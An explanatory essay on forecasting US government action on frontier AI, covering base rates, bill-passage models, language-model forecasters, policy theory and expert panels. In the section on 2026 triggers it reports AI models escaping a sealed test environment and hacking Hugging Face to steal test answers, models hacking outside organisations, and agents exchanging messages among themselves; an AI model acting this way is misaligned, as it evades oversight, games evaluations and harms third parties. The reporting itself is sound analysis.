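Take binding federal restrictions on the release of a frontier model. There was one, the Anthropic directive of June 2026, between Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025 and 6 December 2026. That is one event in 1.88 years, or 0.53 a year. For the following 12 months:

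P = 1 − exp(−0.53 × 1) = 0.41

This 41 percent estimate is much less certain than it looks. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cuts it to 22 percent. Keeping the original, later start date but counting the government's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 as a second restriction raises it to 66 percent. Even with the dates and definitions fixed, a single event in 1.88 years is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with true rates that imply probabilities anywhere from about 1 to 95 percent. The formula is useful in an argument because it makes the assumptions explicit, but one event provides little information about the true rate.

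The formula doesn't give a credible forecast when there have been no events. Congress has never passed a statute on frontier releases, so the observed rate and the forecast are both zero. A common remedy is to add half an event to the count. Half an event in the four years since ChatGPT's release gives about 12 percent a year, somewhat above the 7 percent for three bills at the usual rate. Neither figure accounts for current politics.

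The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. An AI incident can raise the rate suddenly, and for legislation the rate changes on a known schedule. Of the 274 laws from the 118th Congress, 34 date from its first session and 240 from its second, according to the National Archives' list for that session. A constant rate of 137 a year would have predicted about four times as many laws in the first session as there were. A forecaster can instead give each period its own rate, multiply each rate by the length of its period, add up the results and use the total in place of rate × time in the formula.

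### Adjusting for the bill at hand

The sponsor's party is the easiest thing to adjust for. In Yano and colleagues' data, a House bill was about two to five times as likely to leave committee if its sponsor belonged to the majority party. When the Democrats took the House from the Republicans in 2007, the share of Democratic bills that left committee rose from 5.1 to 18.0 percent, and the share of Republican bills fell from 16.9 to 8.5 percent. So an election can change a bill's prospects even if the same sponsor reintroduces it word for word.

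An adjustment to the base rate for a majority-party bill should compare such bills with the average bill, because the base rate averages over both parties. The factor of two to five compares majority bills with minority bills, so multiplying the base rate by it would be a mistake. The comparison with the average is easiest in odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. In the 2007–08 Congress, the average House bill had a 14.5 percent chance of leaving committee, or odds of 0.170. A bill from the Democratic majority had odds of 0.220, or 1.29 times the average, and a Republican bill had odds of 0.093, or 0.55 times the average.

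Applying these factors to the 2.5 percent base rate for AI bills gives a bill a 3.2 percent chance of passing if its sponsor is in the majority party and 1.4 percent if its sponsor is in the minority party. This assumes that the sponsor's party matters as much for final passage as it does in committee.

A forecaster can apply more factors in the same way, but only if each adds separate information. A committee's chair always belongs to the majority party, so applying one factor for "majority party" and another for "committee chair" would count part of the same advantage twice.

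How far a bill has advanced matters more than who sponsored it. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor. For these 11, the rate for reported House bills, at most 21 percent, is a better starting point than the 2.5 percent rate for AI titles, and it would mean about two laws.

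Congress passes many of its laws near the end of its two-year term, so the lack of floor votes by mid-September is weaker evidence against those bills than it seems. President Biden signed the 83rd law of the 118th Congress on 26 September 2024 and the 159th on 23 December. That means 70 percent of that Congress's laws came after mid-September 2024, and 42 percent came in the final two weeks. However, many of those late laws had passed one chamber long before, and the 11 AI bills had passed neither.

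Bills that haven't passed both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expire, and their sponsors have to start again in the next one. A question with a deadline at the end of 2027 therefore covers the last weeks of one Congress and the first year of the next. If the new Congress follows the pattern of the 118th, few laws will pass in that first year.

Some bills are almost certain to become law because the alternative is a government shutdown or a lapse in military authority. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since the early 1960s, for example. Members therefore try to attach their own proposals to these bills. The chance that a proposal becomes law this way is the chance that the bill passes, multiplied by the chance that the proposal is still in it when it does. Usually the proposal is more likely to be removed than the bill is to fail. The 2025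 budget bill became law, but the Senate had first voted 99 to 1 to remove its moratorium on state AI laws.

Tracking a bill by its number can mislead forecasters because its contents may be replaced before it passes. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, points out that the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, began as a short measure on housing taxes for service members. A tsunami-warning bill of about 30 pages became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act. A forecaster who had followed either bill by its original subject would have recorded a success for the wrong policy. Forecasters can also wrongly record a failure when a committee has moved a bill's contents into a larger one, which is especially common with tax bills. The probability that an AI policy passes therefore includes the chance that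 it passes inside another bill, as well as the chance that its own bill passes.

### Statistical models of bill passage

Making these adjustments by hand soon becomes unmanageable, but statistical models can make them for thousands of bills at once. The model by Yano and colleagues predicts whether a House bill will leave committee. It uses *logistic regression*, which gives each fact about a bill a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The basic version uses the sponsor's name, party, state and committee position, and the month and year of introduction. A penalty on the weights keeps the model small by setting the weights of most of the 3,731 available facts to zero.

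They then added the bill's text in three ways. One sorted bills into categories such as trivial, recurring and important. Another estimated how committee members would vote by assuming they would vote as they had on similarly worded bills. The simplest recorded which words appeared in the bill and which words and word pairs appeared in its title.

The team trained the model on bills from 1993 to 2008 and tested it on the 6,571 House bills of 2009 and 2010. Predicting that every bill would die in committee gave an error rate of 12.6 percent. The rate was 11.8 percent for the model without text, 9.8 percent for the one with individual words, and 9.6 percent for the full model. Individual words accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the model without text. Results for the two preceding Congresses were similar.

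The full model's error rate of 9.6 percent makes it look better at predicting survival than it is, because so few bills survive. It identified only 314 of the 828 survivors, and it was right 72 percent of the time when it predicted survival. The words "designate" and "located" in a title pointed to survival because they appear in bills that name federal buildings. Those bills count toward the base rate but have little in common with a bill to license frontier models.

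Nay attempted the harder task of predicting which bills become law. His data cover 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015, about 4 percent of which became law. To predict the outcomes in each Congress, he trained the model only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have had to.

Nay trained one small language model on bills that had passed and another on bills that had not. Both represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. For each sentence of a new bill, the program calculates how well the sentence fits each model and combines the result with the past passage rate for that chamber. It then averages over all the sentences. A second stage combines this text score with facts about the bill's sponsor, committee, length, subject and date. Three statistical methods each make a prediction from these inputs, and a final model combines the predictions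 using learned weights.

Nay reports the Brier score and AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen bill that passed than to a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Past passage rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Full model, bill as introduced | 0.85 | 0.029 |
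| Full model, latest version of the bill | 0.96 | 0.021 |

For an early forecast, the 0.85 for the text as introduced is more relevant than the 0.96 for the latest text. Only 13 percent of the bills ever got a revised text, because most never advanced. A revised text is therefore already a sign of progress, and the latest version of an enacted bill may be the version that Congress passed. The model improved on the base rate's Brier score by about 17 percent with the text as introduced and by 40 percent with the latest text. For the Affordable Care Act, the model gave a 23 percent chance on the original text and 60 percent on the latest, while the base rate would have given 5 percent.

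At introduction, facts about the sponsor and timing predicted passage better than the bill's text did (AUC 0.83 against 0.76). As in the committee data, having a sponsor from the majority party helped a great deal, and a sponsor's long service in Congress helped too. Nay also found that simple rates can mislead. House bills became law more often than Senate bills (4.3 against 2.5 percent), but starting in the House was a disadvantage once the model accounted for the other variables.

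For AI policy, both models are more useful for deciding what to look at than for estimating probabilities. They were trained on data from Congresses that passed almost nothing on AI. An early forecast with an AUC of 0.85 can help separate the plausible bills from the hopeless ones among a few thousand, but it is little help in predicting which of three plausible AI bills will pass.

### Language models as forecasters

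Large language models can read a bill and news about it and its politics, and can forecast events for which no database exists. By late 2025 they were close to the best human forecasters on general forecasting questions. The main ongoing comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

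Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so the October 2025 gap is a poor guide to the current one. The overall score also combines questions from prediction markets with automatically generated ones on topics such as share prices and economic statistics. It doesn't isolate legislation, let alone AI legislation, so a model could score very well while predicting Congress badly.

Le and colleagues ran a closer test using PolicyCast, a dataset they built from 1,260 AI policies. For each of 99 bills whose outcome was known (38 adopted, 61 failed), they gave a language model the bill's summary and provisions and asked for the probability that it would pass. They removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries and told the model that 14 of 558 federal AI bills had passed. In a second version, they also gave the model up to eight dated events from the bill's background.

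They scored the answers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares:

Balanced accuracy = (share of adopted bills predicted correctly + share of failed bills predicted correctly) / 2

Balanced accuracy does not reward always predicting the more common outcome. Someone who predicted that all 99 bills would fail would be right 62 percent of the time but would score only 0.50 on balanced accuracy, the same as tossing a coin.

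| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was US federal | 0.86 |
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model with text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several language-model agents, with a final synthesis | 0.96 |

A one-line rule predicted outcomes better than a language model that was given information about the bill. The rule relies only on a bill's reference class, predicting that federal AI bills will fail and that bills elsewhere have a good chance of passing. It can't show which of two federal bills is more likely to pass, because it predicts failure for both.

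The model with earlier events beat the rule by only three points, or about two to four of the 99 bills. Because 64 percent of the bills had no events on file, the whole gain comes from the other 36 percent. In an audit of 320 proposed events, the researchers confirmed the quotations behind 289, but 229 of the events they kept cite analyses published after the bill. An analyst who already knows that a bill passed may well pick out events that seem to explain why. Background events may plausibly improve a forecast, but this test is weak evidence that they do.

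The 0.96 is even weaker evidence. It came from eight agents that discussed each bill for three rounds before a final model call combined their views. The models' training ended after 64 percent of the bills, so the training data could have included news of those bills' outcomes, and the models may have recalled the outcomes instead of forecasting them. Removing "signed into law" from the prompt doesn't fix this. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-3.5 with a cutoff of September 2021 recovered outcomes for four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards. Le and colleagues also warn that their records of which models and bills they used in some of the passage tests are incomplete.

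Researchers have also had models play the governments and companies involved in a decision, a popular way to explore policy. In simulations of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, no actor changed its official position in ten rounds of argument. By default, none of the 77 coalitions that formed linked American and Chinese actors, but 37 of 72 did when the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc. A simulated deal between Washington and Beijing may therefore mostly reflect the wording of the prompt.

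## How rising capability and AI incidents lead to government action

The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline had no precedent from which to take a base rate. For cases like this, forecasters reason about causes instead. Their usual argument has five steps:

1. A model gains a new capability, such as finding security flaws that experts had missed.
2. Somebody demonstrates the capability, or it does visible harm.
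3. The public and officials pay attention.
4. Officials have a legal instrument that fits.
5. They decide to use it.

A forecaster can estimate the chance of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the estimates. Long chains are less likely than they seem. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance. But governments also act without any incident, so the overall chance that they act is higher than the chance of the chain.

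### Theories of policy change

Political scientists studied the later steps long before frontier models became a concern. John Kingdon interviewed US officials and specialists in health and transport for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three "streams" develop more or less separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political situation, including who holds office. Policy changes when somebody brings the streams together during a "policy window", which may open without warning after a disaster or on a known date with an election. Windows close quickly, so the first acts after a shock will tend to use whatever law or draft already exists, as Lutnick did with a 2018 export statute.

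Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Attention should jump within days, but a law can take far longer and depends largely on whether organised groups use the event to push for one. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act still took another 17 months to become law.

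In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. Policy on a subject barely changes for years while a small circle of officials and industry groups controls it. Then outsiders gain influence, often through a different agency or committee, and a lot changes at once. The theory doesn't predict when these bursts of change will happen, but it implies that government actions come in clusters. A forecast that assumes a constant yearly chance of action will therefore be too high in quiet years and too low once a burst has begun.

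The June order, the Anthropic directive and the September accord all fell within 119 days. If their dates had been random between Trump's return to office and 6 December 2026, they would have come that close together only about 8 percent of the time. But three acts are very few, and counting them after noticing a cluster biases the result toward finding one.

### What set off the acts of 2026

| Event | What followed | Gap |
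|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos and withholds it from the public, April | White House request not to widen access | Weeks |
| The Mythos announcement | Executive order of 2 June | About two months |
| Launch of Fable 5 on 9 June and a report of a way round its safeguards | Directive of 12 June | Three days from launch |
| OpenAI discloses on 21 July that its models hacked another company | Two House bills, 23 July | Two days |
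| The agent incidents, and a resignation at Anthropic in September | Accord of 29 September | Weeks |

The case for Mythos as a cause is the strongest. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* says AI safety and cybersecurity rapidly became more visible in Washington after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names Mythos as the trigger of the June order. Nobody had been hurt, but Anthropic's announcement of what the model could do and its decision to hold the model back were enough to make officials act. A developer can therefore choose the date of a focusing event, unlike an oil company that has a spill. GPT-5.5 had a similar effect on attention, so a similar order would probably have come in 2026 even without Mythos.

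The White House's request about Mythos was also partly self-interested. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, but also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. Anthropic could in theory have refused the request.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a serious alternative explanation for the June directive. The department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress suspects that this hostility shaped the government's treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI got a polite request two weeks later, then clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 by 8 July. But Fable 5 was already on general release and GPT-5.6 wasn't, so the comparison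 can't establish whether hostility made the difference. The reported flaw explains the timing of the letter to Anthropic, though the dispute may help explain why it was so harsh.

The July incidents show how much government action depends on disclosure. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the test's answers. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, in some cases as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. OpenAI's agents had also been leaving one another messages since May and caused an outage inside the company on 4 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's account of an August talk by OpenAI researchers. Congress did not act on any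 of these incidents until it learned of them. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how often incidents become public, which can increase even if the models behave no worse.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits the same day, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two days is little time to write a bill. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors also cited the Fable 5 episode in June, as The Next Web noted, and Representative Lori Trahan was already hoping in May for a deal on Jay Obernolte's wide-ranging AI bill. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The incident probably affected the timing of the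 proposals more than their content, which fits Kingdon's account well.

Some government actions that followed the incidents had little to do with them. The White House finished its review framework in early August, but officials had already been working on it for two months because the June order required it (Fortune, 2026). Illinois' audit law dates from July, but the legislature normally ends its regular session in May, so the bill had almost certainly passed before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack.

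The September accord had too many possible causes to separate. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Anger had been building for other reasons too. On 18 July, protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states, and in a survey published in June, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. The midterm elections were five weeks away. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, which could apply to all of these causes. The resignation probably helped, but it seems unlikely that the accord depended on it.

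### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which lets them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Hashim's view seems more accurate, because poll respondents can name any number of major factors.

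For forecasting, the number of seats the Democrats won matters more than why they won. Hashim expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely now, and on the morning after the vote put the Democrats at up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. Ending debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate takes 60 votes. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The election has therefore raised the chance that Congress passes an AI bill by more than the chance that one becomes law.

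### Combining conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To get the overall probability of a government act, a forecaster needs two of them, one for the world with the triggering event and one for the world without it:

P(act) = P(event) × P(act if event) + P(no event) × P(act if no event)

One possible trigger for government action is a single event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both put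 the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25 percent and by 2035 at 50 percent.

For the experts, multiplication gives:

P(harm event by 2031) = 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16 percent

The same calculation gives 18 percent for superforecasters. Both results are approximate, because the product of the medians may differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give 10, 62 and 90 percent for an event happening by 2050, and 50, 25 and 5 percent for it happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050. The medians are again 62 and 25 percent, and multiplying them gives 15.5 percent. But the three forecasters' individual chances for 2031 are 5, 15.5 and 4.5 percent, with a median of 5 percent. To avoid this error, researchers would have to ask about 2031 directly or multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

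In this example, the government action is a federal law restricting frontier releases by 2031. Nobody knows how Congress would respond to a disaster, so the table uses several assumptions. The percentages in its headings and first column are illustrative, and only the 15.5 percent figure comes from LEAP.

| Assumed chance of the law if there is a harm event | Overall chance if the law has a 10% chance without one | Overall chance if the law has a 30% chance without one |
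|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 30% |
| 60% | 18% | 35% |
| 90% | 22% | 39% |

Replacing a Congress that is slow to respond to a disaster with one that almost always responds raises the overall chance of a law by only nine percentage points. Raising the chance of a law without a disaster from 10 to 30 percent adds 17 points, because the experts think there probably won't be a disaster by 2031. Arguments about AI policy nevertheless often focus on how a catastrophe would change politics.

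Nothing in 2026 came near LEAP's threshold, but the year still produced a binding directive and many bills. The Kill Switch Act lists much smaller harms as grounds for intervention, including 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, which is a thousandth of LEAP's figure. A forecaster who expects action only after a LEAP-sized event will therefore miss government responses to smaller incidents.

If a law takes 17 months to pass after a disaster, as the Oil Pollution Act did, a disaster in the last 17 months before a forecast's deadline comes too late to produce a law in time. If disasters are spread evenly over a five-year forecast, 28 percent of them fall in those months, so a 90 percent chance that a disaster eventually leads to a law falls to a 65 percent chance that it does so by the deadline.

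LEAP's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Under the formula, even if every major harm event led to such a restriction, the chance of a restriction without one would have to be at least 41 percent for the total to reach 50 percent. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the experts mostly expect governments to act in response to smaller incidents or to capability alone.

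### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute applied this method to AI policy at a two-day workshop. The institute is the nonprofit behind that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 people took part, including Metaculus' professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy. On average, only five or six people forecast each question, and the organisers warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

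The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and how much companies and countries cooperated. In one, society had agreed to stop advancing AI at roughly the level of GPT-5. In another, a company's secret work on self-improving AI had ended in human extinction. Participants listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, matched policies to about twenty of the most important, and then made forecasts. For most questions, they estimated either how likely a policy was with and without some earlier event, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without the policy.

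The medians were low for governments and higher for companies:

| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| US limits computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| US restricts models' access to their own programming interfaces by 2027 | 7% |
| US enforces usage-tracking firmware on chips by 2028 | 7% |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
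| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |

In the workshop's best-known conditional forecast, participants gave a 30 percent chance that the US would limit the computing power allowed for training by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. They also gave an 80 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, that implies about a 33 percent chance of a catastrophe by the start of 2025, and therefore about a 17 percent chance of limits by 2025 (0.33 × 30 + 0.67 × 10). The workshop's direct forecast for compute restrictions by 2027 was lower, at 15 percent, despite the two extra years. The discrepancy is small given that only five or six people answered each question, but it shows why conditional and direct forecasts are worth checking against each other.

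The 30 percent is harder to interpret because the organisers defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to voice public concern. The definition therefore already includes official attention, the third step in the chain. Faster progress also makes both catastrophes and regulation more likely, so the two would be correlated to some extent even if officials never reacted to accidents. The gap between 30 and 10 percent therefore doesn't measure the effect of a catastrophe on regulation.

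The workshop's overall conclusion was that meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely, though an incident would make it more likely. "Meaningful" meant reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount. With less than a month left, the conclusion has held up for legislation but less well for executive action. Within about five months of the workshop report, and without a catastrophe, Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. This was close to the event that participants had given a 15 percent chance. The order lasted only until January 2025, and a sceptic could argue that its reporting requirement did not reduce existential risk.

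The events of 2026 also raise doubts about the workshop's view. The June order followed a demonstration of capability, not a disaster, but its review is optional. The directive was binding but brief, and dealt with only one company. By the workshop's standard, there may well have been no meaningful action yet. The forecast's wording also makes it hard to refute, because both inaction and action after an incident support it. Only meaningful action without an incident counts against it, and whether Biden's order was meaningful is a matter of opinion.

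### Company restraint and voluntary accords

Some LEAP respondents expected release restrictions to come late because companies would withhold dangerous models voluntarily, leaving the government nothing to restrict. Others saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as proof that models had become dangerous enough for governments to step in.

Developers' restraint did not prevent government intervention in 2026. Anthropic held Mythos back, and the White House responded by asking it to hold back more. The June directive covered even Mythos 5, which only partners could use. OpenAI's behaviour in August better fits the argument that voluntary restraint substitutes for government orders. The company said its unreleased model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities by its own standards, paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security rules, and announced that the release would take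 longer. Bills and angry letters from Congress followed the summer's incidents, but OpenAI had already done much of what an order about Astra could have demanded. A developer's restraint probably makes a binding order about the model it holds back less likely, while drawing attention to the whole class of models.

Another objection is that shocks do lead to action, but that the action will be voluntary, as it was in September. On the 16th, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate that the summer's agent incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" showed the need for mandatory government standards with compulsory independent audits. The accord followed thirteen days later, and it included auditors but had no legal force. The president could arrange a voluntary accord in weeks and without a vote, and companies facing calls for a law had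 reason to sign it.

This objection is usually right about the first few months after a shock, but it is weaker as a prediction for the next few years. Only five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and a law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would come in December 2027. The accord also allows for such a law. Forecasters should give separate probabilities to an accord, an order and a statute, because an accord can come first without ruling out the other two.

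### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

Officials usually wait for a demonstration or an accident before acting. The economist Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that they act on forecasts instead. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the developer would have to pause and undergo a human audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

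Each question would be worded as strictly as one on a betting market. One of Abaluck's examples is whether, if OpenAI deploys a GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards, access to it will contribute to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

The main difficulty is checking whether such forecasts are accurate. Abaluck wants to test the models against human forecasters first, on frequent events such as release dates and benchmark results. But someone who predicts release dates well may know nothing about biological attacks, and it takes about 300 resolved questions to check a claim of 1 percent risk. A pause makes forecasts even harder to check, because nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened without it. Developers, or the models themselves, might also hide information from the forecasting system, so Abaluck suggests audits and heavy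 penalties.

Abaluck does not set a threshold for action, except to say that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would demand it immediately. Regulators would have to choose at low probabilities, where a small forecasting error could determine whether a company shuts down its research.

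## Expert panels and surveys

Base rates and causal arguments leave many questions to judgement, such as how Congress would respond to a disaster that has never happened. Asking many informed people and combining their answers can improve on a single person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI since June 2025 through LEAP, a panel it plans to run for at least three years.

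### How LEAP works

The institute tries to recruit the people whom policymakers are most likely to consult about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the policy specialists work at think tanks and research groups such as Brookings and RAND, so they mostly study government decisions rather than make them. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

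Few of the experts the panel approaches take part. Of the 4,013 people on its lists for the four groups, 280, or 7 percent, had completed a survey. The remaining 59 of the 339 participants presumably joined by other routes, such as recommendations from invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14 percent of the original list but 28 percent of respondents. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18 percent of the list but only 8 percent of respondents.

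The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers. To bring a group down from 28 to 14 percent of the panel, it would count each member's answer as half (14/28) and everyone else's as about 1.2 (86/72). It adjusts for age, gender, continent and other traits in the same way, repeating the process until the panel roughly matches the original list. Weighting barely changed the main results of the first three surveys. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, and people who expect strict regulation may be more eager to answer questions about it.

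Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with resolution criteria and background data. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The accuracy prizes encourage honest answers most when a question resolves soon, because a forecast about 2034 can't win one until long after the panel's first three years.

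Respondents usually give a probability for an event and three values for an uncertain quantity. They choose the three values so that they see a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance, respectively, that the true figure will be lower. The institute then reports the panel's median for each value.

A median does not show how much experts disagree. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9 percent or less and another quarter said more than 30 percent. Across all questions of this type, 51 percent of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and 49 percent from each expert's own uncertainty.

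A median can also leave out forecasters' reservations. In February 2026 the institute's blog reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, and called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them thought the benchmark's design favoured AI and that an early win wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute's own full report included the caveats missing from the blog.

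Murphy and colleagues sort LEAP's questions into five categories: the inputs to AI progress, capabilities, adoption, impacts, and broad scenarios. Government policy isn't one of them, so a Wave 9 question about release restrictions is unusual.

### The forecast of release restrictions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

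Turning the hazard-rate formula around gives the yearly rate that these figures imply for each period:

Rate = ln(chance of no restriction at the start / chance of no restriction at the end) / years

Between 2028 and 2030, for example, the chance that no restriction has happened falls from 75 to 50 percent, so the rate is ln(0.75/0.50)/2, or 0.20 a year. The rate for the earliest period depends on whether "by 2028" means by the start or the end of that year.

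| Period | Chance of no restriction | Yearly rate if dates mean the end of the year | Yearly rate if dates mean the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2028 | 100% to 75% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 75% to 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 50% to 25% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the dates mean the end of the year, the experts expected a fairly low risk for two and a half years and a higher risk after that. If they mean the start, the rate hardly changes. For a developer planning a launch in 2027, the chance of at least one such restriction that year is about 11 percent on the first reading and 17 percent on the second.

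These figures cover three governments together. If the three were equally likely to act and independent of one another, each would have only a 21 percent chance of restricting a release by 2030. Quoting the 50 percent as a forecast for the US government therefore overstates its chance of acting, perhaps by a lot.

Respondents who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's withholding of Mythos. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was the European Commission using its power to restrict or recall models under Article 93 of the AI Act. Those who expected a late restriction expected companies to restrain themselves, and argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may publish it.

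Events in the following weeks partly supported each side. The Anthropic directive applied to models that were already out, as the late forecasters would have predicted, while the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 came before general release, which is closer to what the early forecasters expected. The panel answered before either event. If neither counts and the lower rate of 0.11 still holds, the chance of a restriction between 6 December 2026 and the end of 2028 is about 21 percent. But the rate has probably gone up, because the government has shown it is willing to intervene.

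LEAP could measure such changes of mind by repeating the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time LEAP repeated a question, in Wave 8. That question was about AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Panel shares reported as probabilities

In LEAP's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in a 2030 vote. The vote would let the institute score answers to an otherwise vague question. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

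The share of votes an expert expects "rapid" to receive reveals little about how likely the expert thinks it is to get the most votes. An expected share of 23 percent fits almost any belief from "impossible" to "more likely than not". One expert might be sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", and so see no chance that it will get the most votes. Another might see a 68 percent chance that it will narrowly win with 34 percent of the vote, against 33 for each of the others, and otherwise expect it to get no votes. The second expert's expected share is also 23 percent (0.68 × 34).

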